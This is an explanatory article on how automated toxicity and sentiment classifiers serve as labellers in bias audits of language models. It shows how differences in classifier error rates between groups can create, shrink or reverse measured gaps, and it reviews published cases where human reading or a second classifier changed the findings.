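# Using automated toxicity and sentiment scores as labels in bias audits of language models

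## How a classifier's score becomes a finding of bias

A language model is a program that takes an opening text, called the prompt, and writes what might plausibly come next. A bias audit tests whether the model treats social groups differently, for instance by writing more abuse after a prompt about Black people than after an otherwise identical prompt about white people. A large audit can produce millions of outputs, so auditors often use a second program, usually a classifier, to score how toxic or how negative each output is, and then compare the scores across groups. "Toxic" is the field's loose word for rude, hateful or threatening language, and each tool has its own definition.

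If the classifier makes more mistakes on text about one group than another, the comparison mixes the model's behaviour with the classifier's errors, and nobody can separate the two from the final number alone.

### From a pair of prompts to a gap

Auditors start from prompts that are identical except for the group they mention. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) filled templates such as "XYZ worked as" with mentions of different groups. OpenAI's GPT-2 model continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", and "The White man worked as" with a list of jobs that began with police officer and ended with president of the United States. Two continuations prove little because the model's output is partly random and changes from run to run, so auditors sample many. Sheng and colleagues drew 500 per group for prompts about occupations and another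 500 per group for prompts about how respected a person is.

Some audits vary the dialect without naming any group. In *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 tweets from African American Vernacular English (AAVE) into standard American English, then had GPT-2 continue the opening of each version.

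In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested three small Gemma models from Google. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt. The researchers ran the text through Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier that returns six scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as insult and threat. They counted a text as toxic, or "flagged" it, when its highest score exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

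What follows is counting. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, a suite of bias benchmarks from Meta, write the rate for a group as

rate = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_K) / K

where K is the number of prompts about the group and each ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags the continuation and 0 if it does not. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates, or sometimes their ratio. For the model Gemma-3-1B, on templated prompts from a set named HolisticBias, Tenorio and colleagues report a rate of 5.30% for prompts about Black people and 3.20% for prompts about white people. The gap is 2.10 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.7. With dozens of groups a single difference no longer works, so Esiobu and colleagues compare each group's rate with the rate over all prompts and report the share of groups that exceed it.

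The choice of prompts matters a good deal. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) takes its prompts from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, which are mostly bland. On those prompts, Detoxify flagged less than 0.5% of the Gemma models' text for every group, and Tenorio and colleagues thought the differences between groups were too small to interpret.

Nowhere in this procedure does a person read a continuation and decide whether it is toxic.

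### The tools that assign the labels

Here, "labeller" means whatever assigns the label, which need not be a trained classifier. The best-known labeller is Perspective API, a free web service that Google's Jigsaw unit opened in 2017. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Perspective scores how likely a comment is to be toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that tends to make people leave a discussion.

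Detoxify is the open alternative to Perspective that researchers use most, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The company Unitary trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions (model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*), so it carries over much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Checking Perspective against Detoxify therefore doesn't give an auditor a fully independent second opinion.

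The ToxiGen classifier, by contrast, was trained on statements written by a language model. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, and almost all free of slurs and swearwords. They wanted classifiers trained on these statements to catch veiled hostility without flagging harmless mentions of a group.

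Sentiment tools measure general tone. VADER, which seems to be the usual first choice for auditing generated text, combines scores from a word list into a number between −1 and 1. Dhamala et al. and Tenorio et al. both count −0.5 or lower as negative. Tone can be a poor guide to bias. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), AAVE text written by models scored more positive than AAVE text written by people, even though the models' text relied on stereotypes.

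Regard classifiers are meant to fix this by scoring the attitude a text conveys towards the group it mentions. Sheng and colleagues built the first one after noticing that two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. An audit that used one of these tools would therefore not count the GPT-2 continuation quoted above as a negative output about Black men.

The newest labellers are language models that the auditor asks for a verdict. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models recognised toxic text better than their untuned versions. Ren, Luo and colleagues warn in *When to Invoke* (2026) that language-model labellers are often inconsistent on subtle material, especially implied hate.

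One audit may use several classifiers. Esiobu and colleagues score RealToxicityPrompts continuations with Perspective, BOLD continuations with the ToxiGen classifier, and templated prompts with the regard classifier. A model's rate on one of these prompt sets is not comparable with its rate on another, because both the prompts and the classifier differ.

### Measuring a labeller's mistakes

A label can be called wrong only by comparing it with a reference label, which is the judgement of human readers who follow stated instructions. The reference label is a standard but does not guarantee truth, and Dhamala and colleagues caution that crowd workers' backgrounds influence their judgements.

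They checked their toxicity classifier, a BERT model trained on one of the Jigsaw competition datasets, against the judgments of crowd workers. They sampled 152 texts and published the results as percentages, which correspond exactly to the following counts out of 140 texts.

| | Readers: toxic | Readers: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 39 | 9 | 48 |
| Classifier does not flag | 19 | 73 | 92 |
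| Total | 58 | 82 | 140 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of toxic texts under the reference label: 58 of 140, or 41%.
- The true-positive rate is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags: 39 of 58, or 67%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags: 9 of 82, or 11%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic: 39 of 48, or 81%.

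An auditor with only the classifier would have reported that 48 of 140 texts, or 34%, were toxic. The readers found 41%.

Precision needs particular care because it depends on prevalence. If only 2% of outputs were toxic and the two error rates in the table stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 134 of the 200 toxic outputs in a sample of 10,000, along with about 1,076 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 81% to 11%, even though the classifier had not changed.

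These error rates also should not be applied to the full BOLD audit. The classifier flagged 34% of the texts in the check but less than 0.5% of all the texts in the audit, so the checked texts cannot have been an ordinary random sample of the outputs. If the false-positive rate had been 11% throughout, false positives alone would have raised the overall figure to around 10%. The check presumably over-represented high-scoring texts, which is a sensible way to find toxic examples but gives error rates for that sample only.

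Gehman and colleagues ran a smaller check of Perspective. Three of them judged 100 texts written by GPT-2, and their verdicts agreed with Perspective's scores 80% of the time. On 100 web documents written by people, agreement was 88%. The samples are small, but one would expect lower agreement on GPT-2's texts because Perspective was trained on people's comments.

### The worst of 25 completions

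Many toxicity results are not plain rates. Gehman and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model complete each opening 25 times, and summarised the Perspective scores in two ways that were widely copied in later work.

The expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's 25 completions. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 completions scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, it had 0.75 and 0.88. To test for bias, auditors compute both measures separately for prompts about each group.

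GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance that a prompt yields at least one completion scored as toxic out of 25, so the share of all completions scored as toxic can be much lower. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per completion would give this result, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. False positives accumulate in the same way. If a model never writes anything toxic but the classifier wrongly flags 2% of its completions, about 40% of prompts will have at least one flagged completion out of 25.

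The result also depends on how many completions the auditor draws. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, draws 10 per prompt, so the same 2% false-alarm rate would affect about 18% of prompts. It also reports the average score over all completions, which does not grow with the number drawn.

### Why software replaced readers

Researchers most often give scale as their reason for using automated scores. The RealToxicityPrompts procedure yields 2.5 million completions for one model, and Gehman and colleagues also scored at least 80 gigabytes of training text, which they say was too much for people to annotate.

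Human labelling is expensive at large scale. Dhamala and colleagues aimed to pay crowd workers 12 dollars an hour and showed each text to at least three of them. If a reader needs ten seconds per text (a guess, and probably a low one), labelling 2.5 million completions this way would take about 20,800 hours and cost about 250,000 dollars for a single model. Perspective was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second.

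Labeling toxicity is also unpleasant, because it means reading abuse for hours, much of it aimed at groups the labeler may belong to. Hartmann and colleagues released a large set of Perspective scores without the texts, to limit the spread of such offensive and distressing content.

Their survey, the best available count of how far the practice has spread, covers 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, through benchmarking, auditing or attempts to provoke harmful output. Researchers tested Perspective itself as a baseline for detecting abuse in 83, measured online discussion with it in 50, and filtered training data with it in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Not all of the 61 are bias audits, so the number of bias audits that relied on Perspective is lower. But the survey covers only this one tool, so it misses audits that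 used only Detoxify, VADER or a regard classifier.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will end on 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users move to another tool. Repeating a Perspective-based audit on new outputs after that date will require a different labeller. These audits were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, and scores drifted.

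### The model's bias and the labeller's bias

A gap in scores between groups can arise because the audited model writes more toxic text about one group, or because the labeller makes more mistakes on text about one group. The literature calls both "bias", and both produce the same kind of number. Hartvigsen and colleagues and Gehman and colleagues both warn that toxicity detectors tend to flag harmless text because it mentions a minority group. These false positives can create an apparent gap where the model has none, or hide a real one.

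In their dialect experiment, Groenwold and colleagues scored GPT-2's continuations and also the last five words of the original tweets and of their standard English versions. No model wrote those last five words, and the two versions are supposed to mean the same thing. One labeller was DistilBERT, a neural classifier trained on film reviews. The other averaged the scores from VADER and TextBlob, two similar off-the-shelf tools.

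| Share rated negative | AAVE | Standard English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, human-written endings | 57.65% | 49.88% | 7.77 |
| DistilBERT, GPT-2 continuations | 53.84% | 52.25% | 1.59 |
| VADER and TextBlob, human-written endings | 19.71% | 20.28% | −0.57 |
| VADER and TextBlob, GPT-2 continuations | 32.66% | 25.73% | 6.93 |

DistilBERT shows a gap of nearly eight points on the paired texts, before GPT-2 generates anything. Imperfect translation may explain some of this gap, since native AAVE speakers judged only 90% of a sample of 156 pairs equivalent, but most of it seems to come from DistilBERT itself. This makes the 1.59-point gap on GPT-2's continuations very hard to interpret. Subtracting one gap from the other would not help, because the continuations are different texts and DistilBERT may err on them at a different rate.

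VADER and TextBlob show the opposite pattern, with almost no gap on the human text and a gap of almost seven points on GPT-2's. Their results fit Groenwold and colleagues' conclusion, that GPT-2 writes more negatively after AAVE prompts, much better than the DistilBERT figures do. But the two tools rated 55% of the human-written endings as neutral. A five-word ending has few words that could match a tool's word list, so the near-zero gap on the human text is weak evidence that these tools treat the dialects alike.

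As a precaution against labeller bias, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions, ideologies and professions with "XYZ" before scoring, so that the name itself could not affect the score. They acknowledge that other words in a prompt can still indicate the group. The method does not work for dialect, because the grammar and vocabulary of the whole sentence indicate the group.

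## How false positives distort the gap between groups

A labeller can classify 97% of outputs correctly and still produce a large false gap between groups. If its false positives fall mostly on text about one group, a model that treats two groups alike can seem to write twice as much toxic text about that group. False positives can also make a real gap look smaller, and the problem grows as models get safer.

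### What a flagged rate contains

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs about one group, and 2% of them, or 200, are toxic under the reference label. A labeller with a true-positive rate of 80% flags 160 of the 200. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless outputs. Altogether it flags 258, which is a flagged rate of 2.58%. In general:

flagged rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

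Statisticians have long used this sum for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers. It also applies to bias audits, which often report flagged rates directly. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, gives the share of generations classified as toxic within each gender, race and religion. In the crowd-worker check of the BOLD classifier, the sum is 41% × 67% + 59% × 11% = 34%, which matches the share that the classifier flagged.

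Misses lower the flagged rate and false positives raise it. As Lee and colleagues show, the two cancel when the prevalence equals

false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + 1 − true-positive rate)

The labeller overstates toxicity when the true prevalence is below this point and understates toxicity when the prevalence is higher. In the example the point is 4.8%, so the labeller overstates the true prevalence of 2%. For the BOLD classifier the point was about 25% and the prevalence in that check was 41%, so the classifier understated toxicity.

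### Equal toxicity, unequal flags

The example can be extended to two groups, A and B. The model writes toxic text in 2% of its outputs about each group, and the labeller catches 80% of that text for both. Only the false-positive rate differs, at 1% for text about group A and 4% for text about group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic outputs | 200 | 200 |
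| Toxic outputs flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 98 | 392 |
| Flagged rate | 2.58% | 5.52% |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

An auditor who has only the flagged rates would report 2.1 times as much toxic text about group B as about group A. The true ratio is 1, and all 294 extra flags fall on harmless text.

Error rates this far apart do occur. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one language model used as a hate-speech labeller flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess fell to 3.6 percentage points when the researchers controlled for wording.

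Collecting more outputs does not remove the false gap. With 10,000 independent outputs per group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. With a million per group, it runs from about 2.9 to 3.0. The true gap is zero, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports the same problem with 35,618 job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The paper estimates the pay gap between remote and other jobs from those labels in 200 resampled datasets of the same size, and the 95% interval missed the true value every time.

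### At least one toxic output in 25

The false gap is much wider when the groups are compared on toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 completions is flagged. If draws are independent and every prompt has the same risk, this equals 1 − (1 − flagged rate)²⁵, which is 48% for group A and 76% for group B. The true figure is 40% for both.

With 25 completions per prompt, the false gap grows from 2.9 points to 28. The ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.6 because neither share can exceed 100%. With 100 completions per prompt, the shares would be 93% and nearly 100%, and the gap would narrow to 7 points. By coincidence, these two flagged rates produce their widest gap in points at almost exactly 25 completions.

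Real prompts vary in how likely they are to produce a flagged completion, which usually lowers the share of prompts with at least one. If all the flags for group B fell on one fifth of its prompts, its flagged rate would still be 5.52%, but only about 20% of its prompts would have a flagged completion, instead of 76%. So two groups with the same flagged rate can differ widely in this share just because one group's flags fall on fewer prompts.

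Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) saw a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models. They varied the sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. The share of single responses that the judge counted as harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one such response among 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts had a small risk of producing one.

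False positives also affect "at least one" measures outside bias audits. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for them and reports considerably lower success rates for several methods of attacking models' safeguards.

### How equal errors shrink a real gap

Suppose instead that the labeller has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3% for both groups, but 2% of the model's texts about group A are toxic and 4% of those about group B are. The labeller would flag 4.54% of the texts about group A and 6.08% of those about group B, a ratio of 1.34. An auditor would therefore report a toxicity rate about a third higher for group B, when the true rate is twice as high.

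The ratio shrinks because false positives add nearly the same amount to both rates, 2.94 points for group A and 2.88 for group B. The difference holds up better, falling from 2 points to 1.54. Subtracting one group's flagged rate from the other's shows why:

measured gap = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing, and here it is 0.77. A perfect labeller has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0 and would reduce any measured gap to zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that researchers comparing models should choose the labeller with the highest J. Unlike precision, J does not change with prevalence, so researchers can use it to compare labellers even if they were tested on sets with different shares of toxic text.

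The argument holds only if the labeller makes errors at the same rates on everything being compared, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations. For social groups, that condition is often in doubt. In the first example, J was respectable and nearly the same for both groups (0.79 for group A and 0.76 for group B), but the false gap was still larger than the true rate.

### Splitting a measured gap into its parts

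When errors differ between groups, which statisticians call differential error, the measured gap has two more parts. Write p for prevalence, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. First imagine that the labeller treats group B's text exactly as it treats group A's. The gap is then the true gap times group A's J. Next give group B its own false-positive rate, which changes the flags on B's harmless text only. Finally give it its own true-positive rate, which changes the flags on B's toxic text only. The result is exact:

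measured gap = J(A) × [p(B) − p(A)] + [1 − p(B)] × [f(B) − f(A)] + p(B) × [t(B) − t(A)]

Suppose a labeller flags 80% of toxic and 1% of harmless text about group A, but 60% of toxic and 4% of harmless text about group B. If 2% of the text about group A and 4% of the text about group B is actually toxic, the labeller flags 2.58% and 6.24% respectively.

| Part of the measured gap | Calculation | Points |
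|---|---|---|
| True gap, scaled by J | 0.79 × 2 | 1.58 |
| Unequal false positives | 0.96 × 3 | 2.88 |
| Unequal true positives | 0.04 × (−20) | −0.80 |
| Measured gap | | 3.66 |

The true gap is 2 points, and most of the measured 3.66 comes from false positives.

Yue and Vance (2026) proved a general form of this split in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of whether language models over-flag comments that say "you". It covers any weighted sum of the labels whose weights add up to zero, such as the gap between two groups or the gap between one group and the average of all groups. Yue and Vance measure each group's errors against the labeller's overall rates instead of choosing a reference group. This changes the size of the parts but not their sum. With groups of equal size, the parts in the table become 1.28, 2.91 and −0.53.

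If the error rates are equal, the last two parts are zero and only the scaled true gap remains. Any labeller that does better than chance has a J between 0 and 1, so equal errors can shrink a gap but, apart from sampling noise, cannot create or reverse one. Unequal errors can create a gap or reverse it. Suppose the true rates are again 2% for group A and 4% for group B, and the labeller catches 80% of toxic text about each group, but its false-positive rate is now 4% for group A and 1% for group B. The flagged rates are then 5.52% and 4.16%, so group A appears to be treated worse. If the false-positive rate for group A were 2.6%, the measured gap would disappear.

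In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call it a widespread misconception that classification errors only pull results towards zero. Researchers who believe this may trust a significant gap because they assume the true gap is larger.

False positives usually deserve more attention than misses because most outputs are harmless. At a prevalence of 2%, a one-point difference in false-positive rates moves the gap in flagged rates 49 times as far as a one-point difference in true-positive rates. But misses can matter more when false positives are very rare. Suppose 2% of outputs about each group are toxic, and the labeller flags only 0.1% of harmless text about either group but catches 80% of toxic text about one and 40% about the other. The flagged rates are then 1.7% and 0.9%, a ratio of 1.9, even though the true rates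 are equal. This could happen if hostility to one group is mostly expressed in slurs, which labellers catch easily, and hostility to the other is mostly veiled.

### Why high accuracy does not rule this out

In the first example, the labeller correctly labels 98.6% of the outputs about group A and 95.7% of those about group B, or 97% overall. A program that never flagged anything would be right more often, 98% of the time, because 98% of the outputs are harmless. Yet most readers of an audit would probably find 97% reassuring.

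A judge can be equally accurate for each group and still report a gap that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that each misbehave in exactly half of their responses. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports misbehaviour rates of 46% and 60%. These rates correspond to catching 76% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagging 16% of good responses for the first system, and catching 90% and wrongly flagging 30% for the second. J, the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, is 0.6 for both systems, so neither accuracy nor J would reveal the problem.

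Real classifiers have also shown large differences between groups despite good overall figures. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), a standard toxicity classifier made errors on only 5.35% of comments, but its error rate on comments mentioning white people was about four times the background rate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran Perspective on 448,000 comments from news sites and found that it was 92% accurate against human labels, but wrongly flagged comments disproportionately often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was small, at 0.12, but as the first example shows, a difference of a few points in false-positive rates can be enough to distort the gap between groups.

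Many auditors report Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. Kappa is 1 when labeller and readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, so a labeller that always chooses "harmless" does not score well. But kappa is still calculated over both groups together, so it can hide a difference in errors between them. In a set of 20,000 outputs, half about each group, with 200 toxic ones in each half, a labeller that makes 39 false positives and 39 misses has a kappa of 0.90, which most people would call excellent. If all the false positives concern group B and all the misses concern group A, it flags 239 outputs about B and 161 about A. The audit would then report about 1.5 times as many toxic outputs about B as about A, when the true numbers are equal. Swapping the groups would reverse the gap.

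Yue and Vance proved that, for a given kappa and number of flags, the measured contrast can fall anywhere in a range, depending on where the errors occur. In their data, even a kappa of 0.9 was not enough to determine the direction of a trend. That is a worst case, and across the labellers they tested, higher agreement usually went with less distortion. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a measured gap is accurate, though low agreement is still a good reason to reject a labeller.

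Most researchers report their classifier's accuracy but do not correct their results for its errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, many in communication research, that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

### Why the problem grows as models get safer

When developers make a model safer, it writes less toxic text, but the labeller's false-positive rate may not fall. The next table keeps the error rates of the first example (a true-positive rate of 80%, and false-positive rates of 1% and 4%) and lowers the prevalence of toxic text for both groups together. The true ratio is 1 in every row.

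| True prevalence, both groups | Flagged rate, A | Flagged rate, B | Ratio | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.90% | 11.60% | 1.3 | 90% | 69% |
| 2% | 2.58% | 5.52% | 2.1 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 1.40% | 4.38% | 3.1 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 4.08% | 3.8 | 7% | 2% |

Toxic text about both groups falls twentyfold between the first row and the third, but the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.1. If the first row were an old model and the third a new one, someone comparing them might conclude that safety training had made the model more biased. A model that never wrote anything toxic would have a ratio of 4, the ratio of the two false-positive rates. The gap in points hardly changes, from 2.7 in the first row to 3.0 in the last, so it is less misleading about the trend, but it is just as wrong about the difference between the groups.

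Low prevalence also hides real differences. If the false-positive rate is 3% for both groups and the true rates of toxic text are 0.2% and 0.4%, the flagged rates are 3.15% and 3.31%. A model that writes twice as much toxic text about one group would appear to treat the two almost alike.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same difficulty at Pinterest, where a language model estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. When such content is rare, the measured rate is too high by a proportion of roughly

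(false-positive rate / prevalence) − (1 − true-positive rate + false-positive rate)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content gives a rate about 90% too high, and about half of its flags are false. As prevalence falls, the error from false positives grows without limit relative to the true rate, whereas the error from missed violations can't exceed the true rate itself. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeller mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping the true-positive rate above a minimum.

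A labeller needs a much lower false positive rate when toxic text is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic text. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag no more than about one in 550 harmless texts if 2% of all texts are toxic, or about one in 11,000 if 0.1% are.

False positives may still be informative. Experts at Pinterest who review the labeller's false positives typically find material that is borderline under the policy. If the same were true in a bias audit, a gap made of false positives might reflect a real difference in borderline text between groups. That difference would be worth reporting as a separate finding, but only after an auditor had read the flagged texts.

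### What the flagged rates leave open

The algebra shows how errors create a gap, but not how large the errors are in a particular audit. An auditor observes two flagged rates, which depend on six unknowns: a prevalence, a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for each group. Even if the labeller catches 80% of toxic text about both groups, very different combinations of prevalence and false-positive rate can produce the flagged rates in the first example, 2.58% and 5.52%.

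| True prevalence, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B | True ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 1% and 4% | 1 |
| 2% and 5.7% | 1% and 1% | 2.9 |
| 2% and 1% | 1% and 4.8% | 0.5 |

The same audit result could therefore come from a model with no bias, a larger bias than the one measured, or a bias in the opposite direction.

False positives cannot make up more than all of the flags, so they cannot create a gap wider than the higher of the two groups' flagged rates. Detoxify flagged less than 0.5% of the Gemma models' text on BOLD prompts, so false positives could have moved a gap there by less than half a percentage point. This limit does not rule out false positives as the cause of the 2.1-point gap that Tenorio and colleagues found between Gemma-3-1B's text about Black people and about white people, because the higher flagged rate there was 5.30%. If the true prevalence and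 the true-positive rate were the same for both groups, a difference of about 2.2 points in false-positive rates would account for the whole gap. People would have to read the outputs to determine whether Detoxify's false-positive rates on that text differ by that much.

Reading only the flagged outputs would solve part of the problem, because it would give an auditor the labeller's precision for each group. The flagged rate times the precision equals the prevalence times the true-positive rate. In the first example, this product is 1.6% for both groups, so the false gap would vanish. But the flagged outputs don't include the toxic text that the labeller missed, so the auditor couldn't tell from them whether it misses more toxic text about one group. In Farahat's job adverts, the labeller's false-positive rate was below 1% in every segment, and an auditor who checked the flagged adverts would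 have found it highly precise. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs, disproportionately the better-paid ones, and the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low.

Error rates from another audit are a poor substitute because they depend on the text as well as the labeller. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 that two different judges often mistook for harmful behaviour. This kind of answer rarely caused such mistakes on other models. A labeller that treats two groups alike on one model's outputs may therefore treat them differently on another's.

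## Published findings that changed with a human reading or another classifier

Researchers can check whether a published gap depends on the labeller by having people read the same outputs or by scoring them again with a different tool. Some gaps have shrunk or changed direction in these checks, while others have remained, including several from 2025 and 2026.

### The flags that remain after detoxification

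The most thorough early check was DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which tested three ways of making a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. The first was to retrain it without the documents that Perspective scored above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the training documents. The second was to screen the outputs with a separate classifier, drawing up to four continuations and keeping the first with a very low toxicity score. The third, PPLM, steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote.

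Filtering the training data and screening outputs greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. On non-toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations was 44% for the original model, 17% with the strictest training filter, and 1% with output screening added.

Welbl and colleagues then had people read 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three annotators per text. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. The annotators' ratings also showed that the methods had reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering, the annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This finding rests on few texts. The researchers planned to take 45 of each 300 texts from the top band of scores, but they had only three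 such texts for the version that combined all three methods.

Perspective need not have become any worse for this to happen, since precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer.

After the training data was filtered, a larger share of the remaining flags fell on text about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts containing "gay" and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Depending on the unclear cases, the share of false positives could be anywhere from 32% to 66%, and only one person read the texts. This reading doesn't show that filtering made the model hostile to gay people,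 and it doesn't justify dismissing all of these flags on the grounds that Perspective over-flags the word.

Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text in general, especially text about minority groups and text in African-American English (AAE, also called AAVE). This bias could not be detected from toxicity scores. It probably arose because Perspective had removed too much harmless text of these kinds.

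### A dialect gap that people did not confirm

Welbl and colleagues also prompted models with tweets, some in AAE and some in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. Perspective scored the continuations, and people rated 100 of them for each combination of model and dialect.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model: chance of at least one flag in 25 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
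| Perspective, filtered model: chance of at least one flag in 25 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| People, original model: average toxicity (standard error) | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| People, filtered model: average toxicity (standard error) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

For the original model, the toxicity gap between the two dialects is 13 points in Perspective scores and one point in human ratings. Welbl and colleagues concluded that toxicity was similar for the two dialects and that the comparison illustrates the limits of automated evaluation. The result is suggestive, but I would not say it refutes the automated gap.

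 The two measures differ, and the human sample is too small.

Perspective's 0.72 and 0.59 are the chances that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged, while the human figures are averages over single continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, Perspective's figures would correspond to flagging about 5.0% of single continuations for AAE and 3.5% for White-aligned English, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The human readers also saw longer texts, up to 100 tokens instead of 20.

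With standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, the 95% confidence interval for the human gap runs from about −8 to +10 points. That range includes zero, 1.5 points, and much larger gaps in either direction. An auditor would need roughly 3,000 randomly drawn texts per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap.

There is other evidence that Perspective treats the dialects differently. It scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. If the model continued in the style of its prompt, the same tendency would probably affect the continuations' scores. But the two sets of tweets may differ in content as well as dialect, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

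### The same text under two toxicity tools

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) scored the same GPT-3 text with Detoxify and Perspective. They divided the average toxicity score for prompts about women by the average for prompts about men, so a ratio above 1 means higher scores for women. For 10-token continuations of BOLD prompts, the ratio was 1.83 under Detoxify and 0.85 under Perspective.

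The two tools gave conflicting results on BOLD at every continuation length and sampling temperature the researchers tested.

| Prompts | Detoxify, women to men | Perspective, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD (Wikipedia openings) | 1.60 to 1.83 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Templates such as "The woman is the most" | 1.22 to 1.88 | 1.29 to 1.41 |

If the two tools are meant to measure the same thing, at least one of them is wrong about BOLD. The disagreement does not show which one, and both could be wrong if the true ratio is 1. Akyürek and colleagues recommended that people read a subsample, but the human evaluation column in their example table is empty.

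Averaging the scores may explain part of the disagreement. Most BOLD text is harmless, so small differences between very low scores can largely determine the ratio. An average of 0.002 for women and 0.001 for men would give a ratio of 2 even if no text about either group was close to toxic.

On the templates, both Perspective and Detoxify gave higher toxicity scores to text about women. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and may share some of Perspective's errors. Even a correct toxicity flag can mislead an audit when the insult is aimed at someone else. Akyürek and colleagues found a GPT-2 continuation about "the ladies" that scored 0.88 because it called a man a fool, and an audit would count that insult as toxicity toward women.

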